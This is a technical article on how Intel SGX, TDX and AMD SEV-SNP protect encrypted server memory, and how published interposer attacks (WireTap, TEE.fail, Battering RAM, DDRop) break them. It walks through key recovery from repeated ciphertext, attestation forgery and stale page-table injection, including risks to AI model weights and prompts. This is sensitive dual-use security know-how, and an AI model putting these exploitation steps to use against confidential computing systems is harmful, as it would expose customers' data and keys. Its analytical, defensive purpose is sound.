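The two figures probably cover different chips. Intel's figure is for machines from before the change. Intel also put SGX in several generations of small servers, which Lenovo Press lists separately from the Xeon Scalable line. The later ones may have had a 512 MB limit with the old engine. By either figure, Intel had to protect at least a thousand times as much memory per processor.

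Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain why Intel did not enlarge the tree. (Intel first published the paper in March 2021.) Customers had begun to run whole applications inside enclaves, so small protected regions were no longer enough. Intel considered two ways to expand them:

- **Store more counters on the chip.** Protected memory grows only in proportion to this storage, so reaching 512 GB would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 times as much of it.
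- **Add levels to the tree.** Each level multiplies the protected memory by eight. Three more levels would multiply it by 512, which is too few from either starting point, so Intel would have needed four.

Extra levels in the tree take up main memory. The processor may also have to fetch several levels to check one line, which uses memory bandwidth and had already slowed programs that relied heavily on enclave memory. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that caching could recover some of the lost speed, but Intel removed the tree instead, leaving a small encryption delay on each memory access.

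The server version, often called Scalable SGX, encrypts enclave memory with AES-XTS. All enclaves share one key, as they did on client chips. SGX never relied on encryption to keep enclaves apart, because the processor checks which enclave is running before it allows access to a line of memory.

Removing the integrity tree exposed SGX to some software attacks that the tree had caught, especially aliasing, in which malicious software reaches enclave memory through a second address outside the protected range. The software could then bypass the access checks and replay old contents. Intel added two defences against such attacks.

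Intel SGX uses one bit per line of memory to record whether an enclave wrote that line. The bit is stored in the extra memory that servers have for error-correcting codes (ECC), which repair bits that flip by accident. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

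The marker can't detect when two addresses inside the protected range map to the same memory cells, because both addresses carry the same mark. Trusted firmware therefore checks the range for such aliases at boot.

Neither defence is a substitute for the integrity tree against an interposer. In Johnson and colleagues' own comparison, server SGX loses integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. It keeps data confidential from an attacker who sees each ciphertext only once, but not from one who watches the ciphertext change over time.

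Intel encrypts SGX traffic on the link between a server's two processors using counter mode, with integrity and replay protection. An enclave's data can therefore be protected against replay as it crosses between processors, but lose that protection on its way to a memory module.

### TDX with logical integrity

TDX extends the marker bit to confidential virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own memory key with a KeyID, and only Intel's trusted TDX module can create valid references to those KeyIDs. If the hypervisor puts one of these KeyIDs in an address, the processor treats its bits as reserved and doesn't allow their use.

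In *logical integrity* mode, an ownership bit for each 64-byte line records whether the last write used a TDX key. Some processors keep the bit with the line's ECC data, and others use a separate table in memory. The processor checks it on every read:

| Last write | Read by the confidential virtual machine | Read by the hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| With a TDX key | Decrypted data | A fixed pattern |
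| With an ordinary key | A fixed pattern, marked as an error | Decrypted data |

If the hypervisor tries to read the bank's balance, it gets the fixed pattern, so it can't collect ciphertexts and look for repeats. It can still overwrite the balance and destroy the data, because the processor does not check the ownership bit when software writes a full line. But the write clears the bit, so the bank's program gets an error instead of a false number when it next reads the balance.

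All of this depends on the ownership bit, which involves no secret. A device on the memory bus can record a line of memory along with its ownership bit and return both later. Intel's original TDX white paper states that TDX does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks.

### TDX with cryptographic integrity

The second TDX mode, *cryptographic integrity*, adds an authentication tag to each line. The controller computes the tag when it writes the line and checks it at the next read. In outline:

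M = MAC(K_M, C, T, b)

K_M is a secret key for the tag, C is the line's ciphertext, T is the encryption tweak, and b represents the ownership bit and a bit that marks damaged data. The tag covers the ciphertext, so it reveals changes to it. The tweak depends on the address and on a key specific to each KeyID, so the tag also reveals a line moved from another address or virtual machine.

Intel's technical paper gives the tag length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others, while Intel's specification requires at least 29. The larger figure may include the ownership bit, though Intel doesn't say so. With 28 bits, a random guess succeeds about once in 268 million attempts. The memory tag is much weaker than the 96-bit tags on a CXL link, but a wrong guess returns an error to the virtual machine, so the attacker can't keep trying unnoticed.

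The tag sits in the ECC storage beside the data and arrives with it, so checking it needs no extra memory access. However, it leaves less room for error correction, and another Intel support page describes the mode as a trade-off against reliability features. An operator with terabytes of memory, where accidental bit errors are routine, may reasonably hesitate to turn the mode on.

Software attackers can alter memory without writing to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Logical integrity may fail to detect the change because the ownership bit need not change. Cryptographic integrity adds protection because the flipped data no longer matches its tag.

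The tag reveals when an interposer has altered a line but not when it has replayed an old one, because the formula includes nothing that changes with time. Intel rates the mode's protection against physical attacks as partial for both confidentiality and integrity, and absent for replay. The integrity rating is cautious, and Intel's note on it mentions only attacks that mix data from different virtual machines without replaying it.

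### AMD SEV-SNP's ownership table

AMD's SEV-SNP also gives each confidential virtual machine its own key. Its first version, on EPYC 7003 processors, uses 128-bit AES in XEX mode, while EPYC 9004 and later processors use 256-bit AES in XTS mode. Both modes are deterministic, so the longer key makes the cipher harder to break but doesn't hide repeated values. The number of keys grew from 15 on the first EPYC generation to 1,006 on the fourth, according to AMD's overview.

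SEV-SNP protects integrity with a *reverse map table* rather than a tag stored with the data. The table has a 16-byte entry for each 4 KB page of memory, which records the page's owner, the address at which it should appear to the owner, and whether the owner has accepted it. For a server with 4 TB of memory, the table takes up 16 GB, or about 0.4% of the total.

The aim, in AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, is that a virtual machine that can read a private page always sees the value it last wrote there. A hypervisor that wants to restore the old balance of 900 has two obvious ways to try:

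1. It writes the old ciphertext over the new one. The processor looks up the page, finds that it belongs to the bank's virtual machine, and blocks the write.
2. It puts the old ciphertext in a page of its own, assigns that page to the bank, and redirects the bank's address to it. Assigning a page always clears the "accepted" mark, so the bank's next read causes an exception.

Only the virtual machine can accept a page. Asad and colleagues stress that it must never accept the same address twice, because the second acceptance would approve any page the hypervisor had substituted. If an already accepted address comes up again, the safe response is to stop. This part of the guarantee therefore depends on the customer's operating system as well as AMD's hardware.

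The slowdown is small compared with that of an integrity tree. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that EPYC 7003 ran about 4% slower on a standard set of integer benchmarks and 2% slower on server-side Java, mostly because of encryption and the table checks.

### Ciphertext hiding

The original SEV-SNP design checks the hypervisor's writes to a virtual machine's pages but not its reads. Repeated ciphertexts can leak information to the hypervisor, although AMD had considered reads harmless because they returned only ciphertext.

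AMD addressed this with *ciphertext hiding* on its Zen 5 EPYC 9005 processors. When software reads a page that belongs to someone else, the processor returns a block of ones instead of the ciphertext. *KVM SEV-SNP CipherText Hiding support for 6.18* (2025), a set of changes to Linux's virtualisation software, lets the host's operator choose whether to enable the feature. Customers can require it in their virtual machine's launch policy and confirm in the attestation report that it is active.

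The feature has no effect on the memory bus, where Chuang, Seto and colleagues recovered signing keys from a Zen 5 system by watching the ciphertext.

### Why access checks do not stop an interposer

The processor uses Intel's ownership bit or AMD's table to check whether a *request* for memory is legitimate. This works against a hypervisor because its reads and writes start in a processor core and must pass the check. Requests from PCIe devices go through the IOMMU, so those from a malicious network card are checked too.

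An interposer returns false data in response to legitimate memory requests and makes none of its own. When the bank's program reads its balance on an SEV-SNP server, the check passes because the table shows that the program's virtual machine owns the page. The memory controller then requests the line, and the interposer returns the ciphertext it recorded earlier, which decrypts correctly to the old balance of 900.

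The hypervisor never touched the page, so no entry in the table changed. On a TDX server that stores the ownership bit beside the data, the recording would include a valid ownership bit and, in cryptographic integrity mode, a valid tag.

Stricter permissions would not help, because the bank's virtual machine is allowed to read its own balance. The interposer can also reach AMD's table. The processor stops software from changing the table, but the table is stored in main memory, so its entries cross the same kind of bus as the data they protect.

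### Processors introduced in 2026

Intel lists both logical and cryptographic integrity for TDX on Xeon 6 processors, whether they use P-cores or E-cores. In 2026 Intel added the Xeon 6+, code-named Clearwater Forest. Tom's Hardware reports that the new processor supports SGX and TDX, but its article describes no new form of memory encryption. Intel's technical paper, revised in April 2026, still lists no protection against physical replay for either TDX mode.

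AMD's next server processor, Venice, is harder to judge. StorageReview lists "physical and side-channel attack mitigations" among its new features without explaining them. They could include tags or counters for memory, or something much narrower, such as better checks for aliasing. Until AMD documents them, buyers have no basis for assuming that Venice detects replay. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives a target of late 2026 for the 256-core model and 2027 for the full range.

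Microcode is low-level processor code that a manufacturer can update after sale. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel has indicated that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine in its current processors, so an update will not add the missing protections to servers already in use.

### The designs compared

In this table, "software" means a design protects against a malicious hypervisor and other host software, and "interposer" means it protects against a device on the memory bus. Confidentiality assumes that the attacker sees each ciphertext only once.

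| Design | Confidentiality | Hiding of repeated values | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TME | Interposer | None | None | None |
| Intel TME-MK, without TDX or SGX | Interposer | None | None by default | None |
| Client SGX | Software and interposer | Software and interposer | Software and interposer | Software and interposer |
| Scalable SGX | Software and interposer | Software | Software | Software |
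| TDX, logical integrity | Software and interposer | Software | Software | Software |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Software and interposer | Software | Software, and partly interposer | Software |
| SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding | Software and interposer | None | Software | Software |
| SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding | Software and interposer | Software | Software | Software |

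## What can a passive tap learn from encrypted memory?

A passive interposer on the memory bus shows an attacker which addresses the processor uses and when an address holds a value it held before, even though it cannot decrypt the data it records. Researchers have used addresses alone to recover most of the words in a document, and repeated ciphertexts to recover the keys that sign attestation reports. Nobody appears to have read a large model's weights this way, although a stolen attestation key could let an attacker obtain them by another route.

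### What memory addresses reveal

An ordinary memory chip needs the address to select which cells to read, and it has no key to decrypt one, so the processor sends addresses unencrypted. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* describes Membuster, an attack that exploits these exposed addresses. It targeted a desktop processor with client SGX, whose stronger memory protection did not help because the attack did not need the contents of memory.

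One victim program was Hunspell, a spell checker used in LibreOffice and Chrome. It keeps its dictionary in a large table and reads particular entries when it looks up a word. The attacker runs Hunspell with the same public dictionary on another machine, notes which addresses it accesses for each word, and compares them with the addresses recorded from the victim.

Caches hide much of this pattern. If a word's entry is still in the processor's cache, the lookup never reaches the memory bus. To get around this, the researchers used the operating system, which SGX assumes an attacker may control, to place the dictionary in memory pages that compete for a small part of the cache. The entries then kept pushing each other out. The researchers could also run programs on other cores to push out more entries.

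The researchers recovered 44% of a document of 10,000 non-repeating words with the tap alone, and 96% with the page placement. *The Wizard of Oz* was harder because its words repeat often. With page placement alone, they recovered at most 21% of it, but adding the programs on other cores raised this to 85%. They also attacked Memcached, a database that keeps its data in memory, while it held an index of emails. Page placement raised the recovery rate for its search words from 34% to 82%.

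These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For Hunspell, the researchers compared several top-ranking reconstructions with the real document and counted the closest one. A real attacker would not have the document to compare against. They also ran each setting only once because their access to the recording equipment was limited. The victim was unlikely to notice anything. Hunspell ran up to 36% slower, and Memcached ran 8% faster because its pages no longer moved in and out of protected memory.

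Membuster needed an analyzer comparable to one that cost $170,000, though others rented for $6,500 to $8,000 a month. Its test machine had only one memory module and a 9 MB cache. In a simulation with a 32 MB cache, Memcached recovery fell to 40% even with both techniques, and current server processors can have several times that much cache.

How much addresses reveal about an AI model depends on what the program looks up. A standard language model reads its weights in much the same order whatever the prompt, so the addresses reveal the size and layout of its layers but not the values of the weights. However, the program also uses a table to convert each token into numbers, and it reads only the rows for the tokens in the prompt. A table with 128,000 tokens and 4,096 two-byte numbers for each takes up about 1 GB, which is too large for most caches, so a tap could reveal the prompt if the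 table were in main memory. On a GPU server, the table is normally in the GPU's own memory, which the tap can't reach.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) used memory access patterns to recover all the weights in a network's first layer and, under specific conditions, some in deeper layers. It used software to track which pages an SGX enclave accessed. A bus tap might miss those accesses, since small pieces of code that run constantly tend to stay in the cache.

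### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Server memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext both times. This matters most when a program handles a secret in small pieces, as many signing routines do.

To sign a message with ECDSA, a common signature method, a program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a public point P on an elliptic curve by k. Nobody can feasibly compute k from the result. To save time, the program splits k into base-16 digits and prepares a table of multiples from 0 × P to 15 × P, one for each possible digit.

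Suppose k is 58, which is 3 × 16 + 10, so its digits are 3 and 10. A toy version of the routine works like this:

1. It computes the 16 multiples in order, each in the same working slot in memory, and copies them into the table.
2. It copies entry 3 into the slot and adds it to a running total, which becomes 3P.
3. It multiplies the total by 16 to get 48P.
4. It copies entry 10 into the slot and adds it, which gives 58P.

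An observer who knows the program watches the slot. The first 16 ciphertexts appear in a known order, so they form a dictionary:

| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 10 | ... | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext in the slot | 4F | B2 | 09 | E7 | ... | 5C | ... | 81 |

The slot then holds E7, followed by 5C. The observer looks these up in the dictionary and gets the digits 3 and 10 without decrypting anything. A real 256-bit k has 64 such digits, but the dictionary still needs only 16 entries.

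The private key d then follows from one line of arithmetic. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. The message's hash z and the curve's size n are public too:

d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

In the toy example, let n = 101, r = 5, s = 51 and z = 30, and suppose the attacker learns that k = 58. Then 51 × 58 − 30 = 2,928, which leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 101. Dividing that remainder by 5 gives the private key, 20. An attacker who learns k for a single signature can therefore sign anything.

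In their poster on the TEE.fail attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a signing routine with the same structure. They build a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts, match each later lookup to an entry, and recover an Intel attestation key from one signing operation.

### Why constant-time code does not help

Cryptographic programmers normally defend against spying with *constant-time* code, which runs the same instructions and accesses the same addresses whatever the secret is. A constant-time version of the toy routine would read all 16 table entries for every digit and use arithmetic to keep only the one it needs. Digits 3 and 10 would then produce the same pattern, so an observer who sees only timing or addresses couldn't tell them apart.

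But the routine has to store the chosen entry somewhere, and the ciphertext written there depends on which entry was chosen. Because the schedule is fixed, the observer can count writes to the slot and know which digit each one belongs to. According to *Obelix* (2025), a paper on hiding such patterns in software, constant-time programs are "particularly vulnerable" to this kind of attack.

An authentication tag would make no difference either, because a passive tap changes nothing.

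### WireTap and TEE.fail

WireTap, disclosed in October 2025, is a physical attack on servers that exploits repeated ciphertext. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue placed a passive interposer on the DDR4 memory of a server with Scalable SGX. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000.

The low price depended on slowing the memory down. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) reports that the team reduced the bus to 1,333 million transfers per second, less than half the usual top speed for such servers. At that speed, older and cheaper recording equipment could keep up. The researchers also emptied the processor's caches so that the values they wanted crossed the bus.

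The Hacker News (2025) reports that the WireTap attack recovered the signing key of Intel's Quoting Enclave, the program that signs attestation reports for other enclaves on the machine. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Later that month, a team that included some of the same researchers published TEE.fail, which extended the method to DDR5 memory and confidential virtual machines. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon servers and AMD systems with Zen 5 processors. Intel also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 among the platforms the work covers. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues say earlier estimates of about $170,000 greatly exaggerated the price of such attacks. Safeheron, a digital asset security company, reports that this attack also ran the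 memory at a reduced speed.

DDR5 servers were harder to attack because the interposer could record only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which gives 16 channels. The researchers worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the modules, then modified the operating system's kernel to put the data of interest on the channel it recorded. They also controlled when the victim ran, so that its steps lined up with the recording.

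An attacker therefore needs both physical access and control of the host's system software. A technician who only inserted the interposer would see just a sixteenth of the traffic and could not choose which part. The company that runs the server, however, already has both.

| | Membuster | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tap exploits | Addresses | Repeated ciphertext | Repeated ciphertext |
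| Protection attacked | Client SGX | Scalable SGX | Scalable SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP with ciphertext hiding |
| Memory | DDR4, slightly slowed | DDR4, slowed | DDR5, reportedly slowed |
| Cost of equipment | About $170,000, or monthly rental | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Observation needed | A few seconds | Key recovered within 45 minutes | One signing operation for the Intel key |
| Secrets recovered | Words in documents and emails | Quoting Enclave's signing key | Intel machine certification key, an application's private key, OpenSSL signing keys |

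On AMD's Zen 5 processors, where ciphertext hiding does not cover the bus, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential virtual machine. They don't report recovering AMD's attestation key. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data.

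### Forged attestations and borrowed GPUs

The Intel key that TEE.fail recovered is more powerful than the one from WireTap. A program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds it and uses it to certify the Quoting Enclave's key. SGX and TDX both depend on this program, so one stolen key breaks attestation for both:

1. The attacker extracts the certification key from a genuine Intel server with current security updates.
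2. They create an attestation key of their own and certify it with the stolen key.
3. They use it to sign a report that describes any software they like, on any computer.
4. The customer checks the signatures, which lead back to Intel, and sees the status "UpToDate".

After the first step, the attacker no longer needs the interposer. The computer that handles the customer's data may have no TEE at all.

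The researchers then tried this on real services. Dstack, a set of tools from Phala Network, runs software containers inside TDX virtual machines. A service that also uses an NVIDIA GPU must show its users separate evidence for the processor and the GPU. The researchers forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own.

This works because a GPU's report proves that the GPU is real but doesn't prove that it is in the customer's server. The customer relies on the software in the confidential virtual machine to connect to the right GPU, and on the processor's report to identify that software. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can therefore pass attestation with a GPU located elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two applications built with dstack, one for programming notebooks and one for access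 to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

The operator could therefore read every prompt a user sent to the language model, and every answer, while the service appeared confidential. Some services have since begun to check a machine's location as well as what it reports.

The team also attacked two blockchain systems. In BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. In the Secret network, all the validating computers share one master key. The researchers used the interposer to take a private key from one computer's enclave, without forging an attestation, and used that key to get the master key. An AI company that distributed one decryption key to many servers would run a similar risk, since an attacker could choose the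 server that was easiest to reach.

### Could a tap read a model's weights?

WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys of a few hundred bits, which a known program processed in small pieces. The same method works poorly on a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up 140 GB.

A block of model weights has far too many possible values for an attacker to build a dictionary of them. Each 16-byte block of memory holds eight two-byte weights. Even if each weight had only 1,000 likely values, a block could hold 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴, different values, compared with 16 for the signing routine's slot. The attacker would also need a separate dictionary for every address.

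The observer also finds few useful repeats in the ciphertext of stored weights. A server writes the weights to memory once and then only reads them, so each block keeps the same ciphertext until the program moves or replaces it. Because the ciphertext depends on the address as well as the data, the observer can't find the parts of a model that contain only zeros.

If a confidential virtual machine loaded a public model and then a fine-tuned version at the same addresses under the same key, an observer could use repeated ciphertext to identify the blocks that fine-tuning had left unchanged. The repetition would not directly reveal the values in the changed blocks.

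In *HyperTheft* (2024), Yuan, Liu and colleagues looked for repeats in a network's intermediate results instead. These results change with every input, and some values come up often. For example, a common step replaces every negative number with 0, so a program may write 0 to the same address many times in a row. The pattern of repeats depends partly on the weights.

They trained a separate network to turn such a pattern into weights for a substitute model that does the same task. The substitute gives similar answers to the original model, though its weights differ. On image tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the substitutes were 77 to 97% accurate, compared with 90 to 98% for the original models. With ten possible answers, a simple substitute scored 68 to 73%, while 21 substitutes voting together scored 91 to 94%.

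This leak is real, but it falls far short of stealing a language model. Most of the networks were small by current standards. For the vision transformer, the experiment protected only the attention layers and treated the rest of the model as public. Some traces were collected through software on AMD's SEV and the others were simulated, so none came from a bus tap.

A tap would miss many writes, because programs often overwrite intermediate results while they are still in the cache. Yuan and colleagues report that the method still worked when they left out 63 of every 64 writes, so missing writes alone may not stop it. On a GPU server, however, most intermediate results stay inside the GPU package and never reach the main memory bus.

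No published study appears to have recovered a language model's weights through a memory tap, or measured what repetition in stored weights reveals. The arithmetic suggests that the stored weights reveal very little. Forged attestation is a more practical threat. A model's owner may send the weights, or the key to decrypt them, to any machine that passes attestation, so an attacker who can forge attestation could receive the whole model without reading any of it from memory.

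Text may also be easier to recover than weights. If a program wrote each new token's ID to the same address, and the rest of that 16-byte block stayed the same, every occurrence of a token would produce the same ciphertext. The observer would have a substitution cipher, in which common words stand out by their frequency. Someone would need to test whether real AI software writes tokens this way and whether the writes reach main memory.

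### What software can hide, and at what cost

A program can hide repeated values by combining a secret value with a new random number, called a mask, before each write. *Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2023) applies masks to existing constant-time programs and describes the slowdown as reasonable.

*CipherGuard* (2025) adds the protection as a compiler translates the program into machine code. Besides masking, it can keep secrets in the processor's registers, where a memory tap cannot observe them, or add misleading writes to memory. Its most efficient form makes cryptographic programs take about 1.4 times as long to run on average. That slowdown is acceptable for a program that signs an occasional message but a serious drawback for one that processes data all day.

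For neural networks, Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before the program stores them. Networks tolerate small errors, so this could add less overhead than masking every value. They leave the idea to future work and don't measure how well the noise protects the weights or how much it reduces accuracy.

Hiding addresses adds more overhead. A program can use *oblivious RAM*, which moves data around and makes extra accesses so that an observer cannot tell which item the program used. Path ORAM, a well-known version, stores the data in a tree and reads and rewrites a whole path through it for each access. For a billion 64-byte blocks (64 GB), the path has about 30 levels. With four blocks at each level of the path, the program reads and rewrites about 120 blocks to use one.

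Memory that could decrypt addresses would avoid this extra traffic, but *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* describes adding decryption circuits to ordinary memory as very expensive. The paper also notes that putting memory inside the processor package would reduce the need for protection.

Customers cannot apply any of these measures to Intel's attestation enclaves, because Intel writes and signs that software. Even if Intel hardened it, a tap could still take keys directly from an application, as the attack on Secret shows. Each developer would therefore have to find and protect every secret that their program writes to memory. Changing the encryption would protect all programs at once, but as Sakurai points out, that requires a new memory encryption engine inside the processor.

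## What can an active interposer change in encrypted memory?

An active interposer on the memory bus can control which ciphertext the processor receives, but it has no encryption key, so it cannot write a value of its choice. Current Intel and AMD server processors accept old ciphertext that was once valid for the same address, and two published devices exploit this. Battering RAM (2025) exposed the contents of SGX enclaves to attackers and broke attestation on AMD servers. DDRop (2026) let attackers copy the decrypted memory of a TDX virtual machine and pass off a backdoored virtual machine as a trusted one.

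Model weights are more exposed to active attacks than to a passive tap, because an active attack can make the processor decrypt the data for the attacker. The size and unpredictability of the data then no longer matter.

### Aliasing, replay and dropped writes

Normally, each address the processor uses leads to its own memory cells. *Aliasing* makes two addresses lead to the same cells. In a toy memory with 16 cells and 4-bit addresses, the bank's program keeps the customer's balance at address 4 (0100 in binary), and the hypervisor owns address 12 (1100). If an interposer flips the leftmost bit of the address in a request for address 12, the request arrives at cell 4.

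The attacker turns the interposer on only when needed, and pauses the bank's virtual machine at those moments:

| Interposer | What happens | Cell 4 then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The bank's program writes 900 | Encrypted 900 |
| On | The hypervisor reads address 12 and saves the result | Encrypted 900 |
| Off | The customer withdraws $850 and the program writes 50 | Encrypted 50 |
| On | The hypervisor writes the saved ciphertext to address 12 | Encrypted 900 |
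| Off | The program reads its balance and gets 900 | Encrypted 900 |

The processor confirms that the hypervisor may use address 12, but nothing checks which cells the request reaches. The example fits AMD's SEV-SNP, where the hypervisor can leave its own pages unencrypted and so read the victim's raw ciphertext. On an Intel server, the ownership bit would block the hypervisor's read, so an attacker has to use their own enclave or confidential virtual machine.

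Aliasing is one way to carry out a replay. An interposer could also record ciphertext in its own storage and play it back, but it would then have to read and drive dozens of data wires at full speed. Battering RAM and DDRop avoid this by interfering only with addresses and commands. The old data stays in the memory module, which helps explain why both devices are small and cheap.

*Dropping a write* requires even less, because the attacker doesn't have to copy anything. If the interposer stops the 50 from reaching cell 4, the encrypted 900 stays there. The attacker can only preserve what the cells already contain, so a useful attack often starts by putting the right data there in advance.

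*CacheWarp* describes a software precedent for this idea. In its attack on SEV-SNP, the hypervisor interrupts a virtual machine and discards changed data from the processor's cache before it reaches memory, so the virtual machine continues with the old values. A processor maker can prevent this attack by changing how the processor handles its cache, but that change does not affect a device outside the processor.

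### How Battering RAM passes the checks at boot

Battering RAM is an interposer for DDR4 memory that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where much of the team works. Each address bit in a DDR4 command has its own wire, so switching one wire is enough to send a request to different cells. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects all DDR4 systems running confidential computing workloads.

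Intel and AMD firmware already checked for aliases when a server started. AMD had added its check after BadRAM, an attack that makes a memory module appear larger than it is, according to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. BadRAM's false size is in place before the server starts, so a boot check can detect it.

Battering RAM lets every signal through unchanged during startup. The firmware tests the memory, finds that each address leads to separate cells, and records a clean result. The attacker switches on the redirection only after this test. The attestation report still correctly shows that the check ran, but the result is out of date.

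Repeating the check while the server runs would make the attack harder but might still miss it. The attacker could turn the interposer on only for the short moments when it is needed, and a check would have to run during one of those moments to detect it.

### One key for every SGX enclave

All Scalable SGX enclaves share one memory encryption key. Ciphertext from a victim's enclave decrypts correctly only at its original address, but an interposer can replay it there after the attacker's enclave has taken over that address. The processor then decrypts the victim's data for the attacker's enclave.

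The operating system decides which enclave gets which page of memory. In outline, an attacker who controls it can read a victim's page as follows:

1. With the interposer on, the victim's enclave writes a secret to address A. The ciphertext lands in spare cells at B.
2. With the interposer off, the operating system takes address A from the victim and assigns it to the attacker's enclave. Any clearing of the page affects the cells at A and leaves those at B untouched.
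3. With the interposer on again, the attacker's enclave reads address A. The processor receives the ciphertext from B and decrypts it.

Reversing the roles lets the attacker write to the victim's memory. The attacker's enclave writes a false value at A, the interposer diverts it to B, and the victim later reads it as its own data. The ownership bit does not prevent the attack in either direction, because both the writer and the reader are enclaves.

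Unlike WireTap, the passive attack on the same version of SGX, Battering RAM does not need a program that handles a secret in small, repetitive pieces, so it could read an AI model inside an enclave as easily as a password. Intel's attestation programs are also enclaves under the same shared key.

Each confidential virtual machine on TDX and SEV-SNP has its own key. If the attacker's virtual machine took over an address from the victim's, the victim's old ciphertext would decrypt to noise under the attacker's key. Separate keys therefore block this way of reading data, but they don't stop a victim from receiving its own old ciphertext.

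### What Battering RAM did to SEV-SNP attestation

The team used aliasing to break attestation on AMD servers. AMD's security processor keeps the fingerprint of a virtual machine's initial contents, called the *launch measurement*, in encrypted main memory until it signs the attestation report. An attacker can record the measurement's ciphertext while starting an honest virtual machine, then start a backdoored one and write the recorded ciphertext to the same memory location. The security processor then signs a report for the backdoored machine that describes the honest one.

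The attacker never learns or forges AMD's signing key. The report contains a genuine signature and a genuine measurement, but the measurement belongs to a different virtual machine. A customer who trusts the report might send the backdoored machine a database password or the key to an encrypted model.

After BadRAM broke SEV-SNP attestation, AMD added a boot check in new firmware to prevent the attack. Battering RAM made the attack possible again on servers with that firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that this type of attack could compromise confidentiality and integrity, and says that AMD plans no mitigation.

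On some processors, attackers can also create aliases without an interposer. *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Arm processors that runs from an ordinary program, without kernel access, and compromises both the Linux kernel and TrustZone, Arm's older system for isolating sensitive code. Christopher Domas created aliases on a family of old AMD chips by changing how the memory controller translates addresses. Ernicke reports in *Alte AMD-APUs geknackt* that changing a single bit was enough, though Domas needed the highest system privileges. In both cases, the processor's protections relied on different addresses leading to different memory cells.

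### Why DDR5 blocks aliasing

Battering RAM does not work on DDR5, the memory in current servers. DDR5 sends commands and addresses over fewer wires in several steps, so one wire carries different parts of a command. A switch that flips the wire for the whole command changes more than a single address bit and may turn the command into a different one. De Meulemeester and colleagues, who include members of the Battering RAM team, call aliasing on this bus impractical.

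DDRop drops writes instead. Three of its authors had previously worked on altering DDR5 commands. *REFault* (2025) describes an interposer that suppressed memory refresh commands so that researchers could measure how easily bits flip in neighbouring rows. That study concerned the reliability of memory chips, whereas DDRop applies a related technique to the security of confidential virtual machines.

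### Why the processor does not notice a dropped write

A DDR5 module does not confirm each successful write. It checks incoming commands for transmission errors, discards damaged ones, and raises an alert so that the processor can respond. Without an alert, the processor treats the write as successful.

DDRop corrupts a write command so that the module discards it, as its rules require. It then blocks the alert, so the processor has no sign of a problem. When the processor later reads the address, it gets the old ciphertext, which decrypts normally.

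An encrypted PCIe link would detect the same attack through its packet counters, which server memory lacks. The memory module's error alert is meant for accidental bus noise and has no cryptographic protection, so it offers no defence against an attacker who can block it.

Each device costs $159 in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and development, and an intruder can install it in minutes. It runs at the memory's normal speed, so an operator cannot detect it by looking for a slower bus. As with TEE.fail, the attacker must also control the host's system software, which here includes the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

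The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5. It is also the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, where earlier work had only read data. DDRop also works against Scalable SGX and SEV-SNP, but its most serious published results are on TDX.

### From stale page tables to all of physical memory

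A virtual machine uses its own numbering for memory, and *page tables* translate those numbers into physical addresses. Whoever controls the tables decides which memory the virtual machine can reach. TDX therefore uses a virtual machine's key to encrypt the tables for that machine's private memory, and allows only the TDX module to edit them.

The hypervisor still supplies the memory for these tables. When it provides a new page, the TDX module first fills the page with empty entries. A table page is 4 KB and holds 512 8-byte entries, so filling it takes 64 writes of 64 bytes.

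De Meulemeester and colleagues attack this step with a confidential virtual machine of their own:

1. They prepare a page of memory whose ciphertext decrypts, under their virtual machine's key, to page-table entries that they have chosen.
2. The hypervisor offers this page to the TDX module as a new page table.
3. The TDX module writes the empty entries, and the interposer drops those writes.
4. The processor reads the page, decrypts the prepared entries and follows them.

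The page table and the virtual machine's ordinary data use the same key, so the virtual machine can prepare valid ciphertext for an address without breaking the cipher, by writing to that address while it still owns the page.

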